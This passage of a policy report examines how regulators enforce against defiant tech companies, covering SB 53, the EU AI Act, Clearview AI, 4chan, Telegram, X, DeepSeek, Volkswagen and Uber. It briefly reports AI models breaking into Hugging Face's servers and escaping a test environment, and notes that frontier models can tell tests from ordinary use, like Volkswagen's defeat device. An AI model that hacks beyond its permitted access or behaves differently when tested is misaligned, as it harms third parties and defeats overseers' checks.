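For a developer with revenue of $500 million, SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation. The FTC's daily penalty adds up to roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year. These amounts won't worry a frontier developer. The older American powers have force because a judge can order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it doesn't, though the company can delay enforcement by challenging the demand. The judge who halted the FTC's investigation of Media Matters relied on the organization's right to free speech, and a developer that sees itself as a political target can make the same argument.

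X has tested two of these powers. In 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company, it settled a privacy case with the FTC, paid $150 million and accepted an order that required a security programme with independent assessments. In 2023 X asked a federal court to end the order and excuse Musk from testifying, and the judge refused. The order had already affected conduct inside the company. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told Congress in 2024 that Musk had instructed staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems, and that long-serving employees had stopped this for fear of breaking the order. An order can therefore work on a company whose owner resents it, as long as some employees worry about the consequences, but it protects less when those employees leave.

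Congress got a less useful result when the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of X, Snap and Discord in November 2023 for a hearing on child sexual exploitation online. X and Discord refused to accept the subpoenas, so the committee had to ask US marshals to deliver them. The subpoena forced Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, to testify publicly under oath in January 2024, about ten weeks later, but it could not force X to change its product.

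Congressional subpoenas also depend on politics. The majority party controls them, and Democrats won both houses, so Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue them from January 2027. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute anyone who defies one. An executive with allies in the White House therefore takes a smaller risk by ignoring Congress than it appears from the table.

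### Small teams and long procedures

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 people in July 2026. The AI Office as a whole is larger and doesn't need many engineers to send letters, but it does need them to test a frontier model, particularly if the developer is unhelpful and releases a new version every few weeks.

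Hiring outside experts only partly solves the problem. The Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but it also counts against many of the people best qualified to do the work, because AI companies are the main customers for this kind of testing.

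Formal action takes much longer than a request. The Commission opened proceedings against X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and announced its first fine in December 2025. A developer can replace its main model several times in two years, and a finding about the first version may no longer describe the one that people are using. Interim measures could shorten this, but only where the danger is urgent. (Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe is a separate difficulty.)

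### Gaps in the law

The new laws were a poor fit for the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. California decided that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's (2026) *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company's servers need not involve any of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

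The EU has a similar problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act's duties for developers generally begin when they place a model on the EU market, so a company can argue that they don't apply to an unreleased model. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents anyway. Both companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission, but a hostile developer would probably take the argument to court.

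SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk don't help much with harms that affect one user at a time. For those, consumer or data-protection law will usually be more useful to a regulator.

### Paper compliance

A developer can also answer every question without changing anything. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawals.

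The training-data summaries show how this can happen. The law required them, but many companies that produced one put very little in it. The Commission could see without an inspection that a summary was missing or thin. If a company gave a detailed and confident account of safety tests it never ran properly, the Commission would find that much harder to detect unless an employee came forward or officials ran the tests themselves.

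SB 53 has the same weakness, because it lets companies design their own safety practices. Ziosi defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly, provided the state can verify what it receives, and argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials anything like the EU's right to test a model. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by writing a vague framework that commits it to very little.

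## Unpaid fines and the personal liability of executives

If a company with an unpaid fine has an office or a bank account in the regulator's country, officials can seize what it owns there. If it has neither, the regulator needs help from a court in the company's home country, which it rarely gets. Some authorities and campaigners have therefore sought to hold executives personally liable.

### Clearview AI's European fines

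Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from social media and other websites and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to their sources. Between 2022 and 2024, five European data-protection authorities fined the company.

| Country | Announced | Fine | What happened next |
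|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Italy tried to notify Clearview through its New York consulate and got no reply |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Nobody from Clearview came to collect the notice |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Clearview didn't show that it had complied |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Clearview ignored this penalty too |
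| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview replied that EU law did not apply to it |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, found that the company had paid none of this by April 2025.

France tried hardest to escalate. In 2021 its regulator, the CNIL, formally ordered Clearview to stop and got no answer, and the company skipped its hearing the following year. The CNIL then fined it €20 million and gave it two months to comply, after which each day of delay would add €100,000. According to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*, the company sent no evidence of compliance by the deadline, and the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million, which corresponds to 52 days. The daily penalty put little pressure on Clearview because the company had no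 reason to expect to pay it.

Greece had trouble even delivering its decision. The data-protection authority sent it through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, consular staff recorded that no representative had come to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority never expected to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine for symbolic reasons.

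The fines don't seem to have stopped the processing either. Several authorities ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data, and it apparently has not done so. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company can't pick out the pictures to delete. Yet Clearview told the Hamburg data-protection authority that it had deleted some data, which suggests it can remove at least some people's data when it wants to.

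Europe has had more success in keeping Clearview's product out. The company says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that its tool appeared to be accessible from there only through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Regulators could punish European users even when they couldn't reach the seller. Sweden fined its own police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned organisations that they risked heavy penalties if they did the same. Being kept out matters to a company that wants European business, but it does little for the Europeans whose faces are in the database, since police elsewhere can still search for them.

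Clearview is more responsive in the United States, where courts can reach its assets. It has negotiated settlements of privacy lawsuits there, though an appeals court threw one out in July 2026, as Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports.

### Why foreign courts don't collect fines

Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes. If a French court orders an American company to pay a supplier, the supplier can ask an American court to collect the debt. Fines are different because a state imposes them to punish a breach of its own public law, and most countries' courts refuse to enforce another state's penalties. The US Supreme Court stated this principle in 1825. The model statute that most American states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines and other penalties.

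The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, commissioned a study of this problem in 2021, before any of the fines on Clearview. As Solomon summarises it, the study classed GDPR fines as matters of public law, which countries normally exclude from cross-border enforcement unless a treaty provides otherwise. The EU and the United States have no such treaty. The study suggested formal agreements between European and foreign regulators as a stopgap, and also suggested treating serious breaches like cross-border crimes. The CNIL has reportedly asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help, but an American agency can help only if it is willing and has the legal power.

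To prevent the problem, the GDPR requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview never appointed one, which was a further breach, but the only sanction was another fine. The AI Act imposes a similar duty on most foreign developers of general-purpose models, with the same weakness. A developer with European offices and paying customers will probably comply, but one that rejects European law altogether, as DeepSeek's owners did in Italy, can ignore the duty.

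### The British appeal

In Britain, Clearview chose to fight in court, so it has had to explain itself. The Information Commissioner fined it in May 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days from 19 October 2026. The judgment still appears to be pending.

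The arguments are about how far the law extends, and Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three grounds of appeal:

1. Clearview denies that it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. Monitoring is what brings a company with no British office under the law.
2. It also denies that its processing "relates to" monitoring by its customers, which would be enough on its own.
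3. Failing that, it argues that its work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside the law, because British data-protection law doesn't regulate foreign states.

Privacy International, a campaign group that is supporting the Commissioner in court, answers the third point by arguing that only a state, not a private contractor, can claim state immunity. The group also argues that the whole appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) notes that the court is interpreting the EU's version of the law as well as the British one. The ruling won't bind judges in the EU, but they may well read it.

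The deletion order probably matters more to Clearview than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview can't separate British faces from the rest, full compliance might mean deleting everything. Companies tend to exaggerate such dangers in court, and even if the Commissioner wins in Britain, there will be no easy way to enforce the order in America. But Clearview would have less reason to spend four years contesting the order if it were certain it could ignore it.

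### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has run into the same obstacle under the Online Safety Act, which covers websites with users in the UK. In April 2025 it demanded that its best-known opponent, the American message board 4chan, hand over its assessment of the risk from illegal content. 4chan had told advertisers that about 7% of its 20 million monthly visitors were British, according to the court opinion excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). Those roughly 1.4 million people are the site's second-largest national audience.

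4chan didn't hand over the risk assessment. Ofcom (2025) fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day up to £6,000, and listed the case under providers "which fail to engage". In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 over the missing risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service (*4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, Ofcom, 2026). The total since October 2025 is £546,000.

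4chan has paid none of the Ofcom fine. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom sent payment details in July 2026, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. In the accompanying letter, he pointed out that 4chan had no assets in the UK and that Ofcom would have to pursue the fine in an American court.

4chan had already tried to get an American court to stop Ofcom. In September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit because Ofcom, as part of the British state, is immune from it. Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the ruling left open whether the fines violate the constitutional right to free speech and whether Ofcom could collect them. Contreras remarked that American courts don't have to enforce foreign penalties, which isn't binding but is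 unlikely to encourage Ofcom to try collecting the fines there.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a political blog's account that, of the sites that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on unchanged. Dawes conceded that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it couldn't recover the money.

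Counting payments alone understates what Ofcom achieved. A site that leaves Britain to avoid a fine no longer exposes British children to its content, except those who use a VPN. Fined companies are also the most stubborn, since many others change course before being fined. Byrne (2026) says in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that about 200 American platforms have received Ofcom's orders and only four refused, all of them his clients. Open defiance still seems to be rare, although Byrne has an interest in the case and platforms that didn't refuse haven't necessarily complied.

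A fine can also be followed by a change in conduct, even when the company first ignored the regulator. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for not answering a formal demand for information (Ofcom, 2026). The provider's site had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom announced the fines. Such a site earns money from its visitors and may want to keep the British ones. 4chan's lawyer, however, says his client would accept being blocked in Britain and losing its visitors there.

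### When a government defends its company

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about whether an account was genuine, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had not given researchers proper access to public data. The last finding makes this one of the few fines anywhere for obstructing outside scrutiny. Courts in EU countries enforce the Commission's fines, and because X has a headquarters in Dublin, it can't rely on having no assets there to seize.

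X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case, arguing that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. This was the department's second intervention for one of Elon Musk's companies in three months, after one in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

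The department can add arguments to the case, but only the judges can cancel the fine. Its support matters more as a political signal. The US and the EU have been negotiating over tariffs, and in December 2025, weeks after the fine, the State Department barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation from entering the US. An official considering a much larger fine now has to think about retaliation against people as well as trade. The Commission says nothing will change and has so far defended the fine.

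Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would each remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over fines and orders like the ones 4chan received.

A company can't count on this protection permanently. Musk and President Trump fell out publicly in 2025 before making up, and a government that depends less on an executive's friendship might not intervene. Clearview has steadier support at home because American agencies use its product. Solomon reports that the company had about $9 million in federal contracts and counted the immigration enforcement agency among its top clients.

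### The arrest of Pavel Durov

Police can arrest a company's chief executive, even though they can't arrest the company itself. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport, near Paris. Telegram had been ignoring official requests from French investigators even though child abuse material was circulating on it, according to Noude's profile of Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who led the inquiry (*Elon Musk*, 2026).

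Four days later, investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation for offences that included complicity in crimes on the platform and refusing to give authorities information. In French procedure, this step requires serious or consistent evidence and comes before any decision to hold a trial. The judges set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France.

Telegram changed its terms within a month. It had said it would disclose a user's data only in terrorism cases. On 23 September it said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users suspected of a wider range of crimes in response to valid legal requests.

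Telegram's own figures show a steep rise in the number of French requests it met during 2024:

| Quarter of 2024 | French requests met |
|---|---|
| January to March | 4 |
| April to June | 6 |
| July to September | 210 |
| October to December | 673 |

The American figures also rose. The technology news site 404 Media reported in January 2025 that Telegram had met 14 US requests, covering 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024. By the end of 2024, the total was 900 requests, covering 2,253 users.

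Few measures against a defiant company have changed its behavior so much so quickly, but the arrest may not explain the whole change. Durov said that more European authorities had begun sending requests to the correct address, and police may also have asked more often once they expected an answer. The table doesn't show how many requests Telegram received or turned down. But Durov also said that Telegram was already meeting more than 2,000 requests a quarter from India before the arrest, so it evidently had the staff and systems to answer police and had not been using them much for France.

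The judges let Durov leave France temporarily in March 2025 and lifted the travel ban that November. He therefore has less to fear from day to day than when Telegram changed its terms, so later figures will better show whether the change lasts. Telegram became more open with the police but not with the public, and researchers and journalists gained no new right to answers.

### The French inquiry into X and Musk

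Brousse's unit at the Paris prosecutor's office also opened an inquiry into X in January 2025, initially over suspicions that the company had manipulated its algorithm and fraudulently extracted data. On 3 February 2026 police searched X's Paris office, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. If a company has an office that police can search, they can obtain documents without the company's agreement.

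The prosecutors later widened the inquiry to suspected complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, sexual deepfakes made by Grok, and denial of crimes against humanity. They invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a voluntary interview on 20 April, but neither came.

Investigating judges took over the inquiry in May. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation, the status Durov received. If Musk and Yaccarino ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation. No such step appears to have become public since. Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated.

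So far the inquiry has not produced anything like Telegram's reversal. Durov is a French citizen and was in France when the police arrested him. Musk is in the United States. The US government would have to agree to extradite him, and it is backing his company in another European case. A warrant would still make it risky for him to visit Europe, where his car company Tesla has a large factory. That would be inconvenient, but it would put much less pressure on him than Durov faced during months under a judge's travel ban.

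### The complaint against Clearview's managers

Campaigners want to use the same approach against Clearview. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR lets EU countries add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. The offence carries up to a year in prison and requires intent to profit unlawfully or to harm someone.

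A criminal case would give prosecutors tools that data-protection authorities lack, including arrest warrants valid across the EU. noyb says executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The complaint is only a request, and no charges appear to have followed. Prosecutors would have to prove what individual managers knew and intended, which is harder than showing the company broke the rules.

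The Dutch data-protection authority confirmed to Solomon that it was examining whether Clearview's directors are personally liable for the company's violations, a route that doesn't need a criminal court. It would give no details, and refused a public-records request on the grounds that even the file names would reveal too much.

### Objections to holding executives liable

Restrictions on a suspect can amount to punishment before a trial. Durov was barred from leaving France for about seven months, though no court had convicted him of anything. He could, however, challenge the restrictions before judges, who eventually removed them. Critics of the inquiry into X can also point to a book Brousse published in September 2026, which, according to Noude, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The investigating judges make that decision independently, but a prosecutor who publicly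 argues for it while the case is open makes Musk's charge of political motives easier to believe.

Authorities may also arrest the wrong person. Brazilian police detained Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, in March 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drug case. WhatsApp operated separately from Facebook and said it didn't have the messages. Another judge freed Dzodan the next day. Staff in a local office are easier to find than the founder, but often have no power to do what the authorities want. Threatening them also gives a company a reason to close the office, which leaves the regulator with less leverage.

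The objection about speech is strongest for small sites. Byrne argues that foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans, and a website available worldwide could in theory have to follow the laws of nearly 200 countries. Age checks for British visitors are a weak example of this, because a site can limit them to those visitors or leave the British market. The worry is more serious when an order affects what people everywhere can read, or when a law is so vague that a manager facing prison would remove lawful material to be safe.

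Privacy is also at stake, because police can use an internet address to identify a journalist's source as well as a distributor of child abuse images. The rise in the number of requests that Telegram met is a good measure of its compliance, but whether people are safer depends on what the requests were for, which can't be determined from the totals.

Repressive governments already threaten individuals to make companies comply. In September 2021, during a Russian election, the authorities threatened local employees of Google and Apple with prosecution, and both companies removed an app that helped people vote against the ruling party. Russia had passed a law that summer requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which gave officials people to threaten. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, says he left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security service data about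 Ukrainian protesters. All of this happened before France arrested Durov, so French restraint would not have protected those employees. But if a company gives in when France arrests its founder, it shows other governments that arrests work.

These objections are weaker against a narrow offence than a broad one. Britain's Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to make a company name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted if the company fails to answer a demand for information and the manager didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent that. The manager isn't liable under this offence for what the company's users write, and can avoid the risk by making sure the company answers. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, where only the developer can be fined. Even the British offence depends on the company having named someone British police can reach, and 4chan says it has nobody in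 Britain.

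## Licences, certification and national bans

A government can require a licence or certificate before a product is sold, or ban a service after something goes wrong. These measures are harder to evade than a fine, which a company can leave unpaid for years, because they don't depend on the company's money or cooperation. Somebody still has to enforce them, usually internet providers in the case of a website. Indonesia and Malaysia relied on providers when they blocked Grok in January 2026.

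### Volkswagen's diesel certificates

Nobody may sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its exhaust meets federal limits. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air-quality regulator, CARB, explains that a car can't get a certificate if it has a "defeat device", which weakens the emissions controls in normal driving. Volkswagen nevertheless obtained certificates for diesel cars with defeat devices from the 2009 model year onwards, because its software detected the official test and kept the controls fully on only during the test.

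In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* puts the worst emissions at 40 times the limit.

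For more than a year, Volkswagen told the regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the results. In December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still broke the limit. CARB and the EPA then told Volkswagen they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the discrepancy. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, as Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds* recounts.

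The refusal put pressure on Volkswagen because a certificate covers only one model year. The company had new cars waiting, and each week without a certificate delayed their sale. The regulators could keep refusing until Volkswagen gave an explanation that fitted the measurements, without having to prove what the software did.

Even then, Volkswagen admitted only part of what it had done. On 2 November 2015 the EPA accused it of using a similar device in cars with larger, 3.0-litre engines, which the company denied. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that on 19 November company officials admitted the device was in all its US 3.0-litre diesels since 2009. The following January, California rejected the company's plan for repairing the smaller engines, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Volkswagen withdrew its application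 to certify its 2016 diesels and later stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States. It has not resumed, although criminal charges and settlements worth more than $20 billion were probably a bigger reason than the missing certificates.

Certification had also failed for about six years before anyone noticed. The official test was predictable, so Volkswagen could design a car to pass it. Within a week of exposing the scandal, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. A certificate for AI models would have the same weakness, since researchers have found that frontier models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

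### Uber's London licence

Transport for London (TfL) licenses the city's minicab companies and must decide whether each is "fit and proper". In September 2017 it decided Uber was not. Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018) summarises the reasons. Uber had misled TfL and the High Court about how its bookings worked and shown a disregard for public safety. Related companies had also used software called Greyball, which showed suspected inspectors in other cities a fake version of the app so they couldn't catch a driver.

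| Date | Decision on Uber's licence | Made by | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Granted | TfL | 5 years |
| September 2017 | Refused | TfL | |
| June 2018 | Granted on appeal | Magistrates' court | 15 months |
| September 2019 | Granted | TfL | 2 months |
| November 2019 | Refused | TfL | |
| September 2020 | Granted on appeal | Magistrates' court | 18 months |
| March 2022 | Granted | TfL | 30 months |

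Uber's tone changed within days of the first refusal, when its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published an apology to Londoners. By the appeal in June 2018, the company accepted that TfL had been right to refuse. ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* lists its changes, including round-the-clock telephone support, limits on drivers' hours, and improvements to insurance and crime reporting. TfL was satisfied enough to stop opposing the licence, according to Fortune's *Uber Wins Appeal and Gets 15-Month License to Operate in London* (2018). The magistrate still attached strict conditions, among them an independent report on Uber's compliance every six months.

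Those changes didn't prevent a serious new failure. Unauthorised drivers uploaded their own photographs to other drivers' accounts and picked up passengers in their place. CiTTi Magazine reports that they made at least 14,000 trips this way, all uninsured. When TfL refused the licence again and Uber appealed, the court heard unchallenged evidence of many breaches during the 15-month licence. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, explain that the judge still granted a licence because Uber had since corrected the breaches.

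TaxiPoint's *Uber win London operators licence appeal* (2018) notes that Uber could keep operating while it appealed, so it never had to stop work. The threat of losing its London licence was still serious, because London was one of five metropolitan areas that together supplied about a quarter of Uber's ride bookings in 2018. The short licences probably had more effect than the refusals. Uber knew it would have to defend its record again within months, and TfL had reports it could use to check that record.

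### X's suspension in Brazil

In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over Supreme Court orders to block accounts, many of which belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilian law required the company to have a legal representative in the country. When X wouldn't name one, Justice Alexandre de Moraes issued an order on 30 August for internet providers to block it. A panel of his colleagues upheld the order.

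The court required X to block the accounts, pay its outstanding fines and appoint a representative, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*. Musk, who had called Moraes a censor and an authoritarian, was giving up access to between 20 and 40 million users in one of X's largest markets.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to cover the fines (Interaksyon's *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*). This gave the court access to money that X no longer kept in Brazil, but the step was questionable because Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders. As an internet provider, Starlink was also supposed to block X. It refused at first but complied after a few days, because the telecoms regulator could have taken away Starlink's licence.

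X briefly came back online in mid-September through what it called an "inadvertent" technical workaround (Fortune, 2024). It had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other sites, so providers couldn't easily block X's new addresses without cutting off those sites too. Moraes threatened further fines, and X went offline again.

By the end of September X had named a representative and blocked the accounts. It then owed R$28.6 million (about $5.1 million) in fines, including roughly R$10 million for its brief return during the block (Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024)). The company sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed its reinstatement by several days (Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024)). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

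Musk had ignored fines and orders from the same court for months, so losing the Brazilian market is the most likely reason he complied. X still disagreed with the court and explained little to the Brazilian public. But it met all of Brazil's demands, and Brazil does not appear to have suspended it again.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek has no Italian office and needs no Italian licence for its website. On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, the Garante gave the company 20 days to explain what it did with people's data. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, DeepSeek replied well before the deadline but left the main questions unanswered.

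DeepSeek disputed that EU law applied to it and said that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and had removed its app from the Italian app stores, according to the regulator's order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). When officials checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but registered users could still log in through the website. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly serving people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately.

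The order against DeepSeek by Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, bound only the company, although the regulator's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), announced that it had blocked DeepSeek. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reports that Italian law let authorities make internet providers block sites for copyright infringement and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy. The Garante wrote to an association of smaller providers to point out the offence. The providers said they were open to discussion but did not block DeepSeek.

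The clearest evidence that the order didn't work comes from another Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the chatbot was supposed to be blocked, AGCM officials asked it how it was feeling and whether it could explain Pythagoras's theorem. It answered, and AGCM (2025) quotes one of the replies.

The AGCM had opened a case that April because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot invents things. This time the company cooperated. It asked to see the case file, attended a hearing in September and answered the authority's questions. In December the AGCM accepted a set of promises, made them binding and closed the case without finding a breach. DeepSeek undertook to:

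- show permanent warnings in Italian, including on the registration page;
- translate its terms of use into Italian;
- reduce the number of false answers its models give.

DeepSeek had 90 days to do this and 120 days to report back. If it breaks the promises, the AGCM can fine it up to €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. Outsiders can easily check the warnings, but the promise about false answers has no target, so DeepSeek could claim to have kept it after almost any improvement.

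DeepSeek probably cooperated because the AGCM asked for so little. A banner is easy to add, whereas the Garante also objected to the storage of users' data in China, which would be much harder to change. DeepSeek's promises also undermine its claim to the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market. The AGCM observed that the Italian version of the site would be its first adaptation for any country. DeepSeek also agreed to show its Italian terms to visitors with Italian internet addresses, so it can evidently recognise most of them and could block them if it wanted to obey the Garante's order.

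Accounts differ on whether the Garante's order against DeepSeek is still in force. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, wrote that DeepSeek had returned after making commitments on data protection. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a much more detailed study, found the ban still in force at the end of January 2026, and the AGCM's decision mentions no reinstatement. The Garante doesn't appear to have lifted the order since, so the ban seems to be legally in force but ineffective in practice, at least on the web.

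South Korea achieved much more with a milder measure. DeepSeek answered the privacy regulator's first questions on 31 January 2025 and admitted that it had overlooked Korean law. The regulator then recommended that it suspend new downloads, and the company withdrew its app from the stores on 15 February, though existing users kept their access. Over the next ten weeks DeepSeek appointed a local representative, added age checks, let users keep their prompts out of training and stopped sending prompts to a ByteDance company. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, subject to inspections at least twice a year.

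Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because the regulator had previously made a company destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than Italy. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and faced a dozen investigations at once, so some of its silence in Europe may have been due to disorganisation.

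### Permission in advance and bans afterwards

A company that needs permission has to show that it meets the standard, whereas an authority that wants to ban an existing service has to show what is wrong with it, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. Delay also hurts a company that is waiting for permission. Volkswagen lost sales while it argued about the 2016 models, but a chatbot maker under investigation keeps its users until it is banned. Uber is a partial exception because British law let it trade during its appeals. A licensing system for AI with the same rule would be much weaker.

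Every company has to go through licensing, including small ones that have done nothing wrong, and large companies can better afford the lawyers and tests. A regulator that is slow or too close to the industry may keep out a safer competitor. A ban affects only the company that has caused trouble, but it usually comes after the harm has happened.

A foreign website can ignore a licensing rule as easily as a fine unless someone can block it. This is why Brazil's requirement to have a representative worked and the EU's did not work quickly against DeepSeek. DeepSeek named a European representative only in May 2025, a week after the Greek data-protection authority ordered it to. It did respond quickly to that narrow order, and Christakis and Raj recommend that regulators concentrate on simple duties like this one, where nobody can dispute whether the company has complied.

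Governments can also ban a type of product without singling out a company. Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026) reports that an EU ban on apps that generate sexual deepfakes has just taken effect. The ban is too recent to judge.

### Certification for AI models

Neither EU nor US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal only after its release.

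Some uses of AI need clearance. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews most software that reads medical scans before hospitals can buy it. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants, to assess whether the systems comply with the Act before selling them. But most makers can do this assessment themselves, and the EU has postponed the requirement until at least December 2027.

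China comes closest to licensing chatbots. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under a 2024 standard, they are to test the model with at least 2,000 questions, and it must refuse at least 95% of those on a list of questions it should not answer. The Chinese system shows that a government can examine chatbots before release, but much of the assessment concerns political content, which makes it a poor model for anyone worried about censorship.

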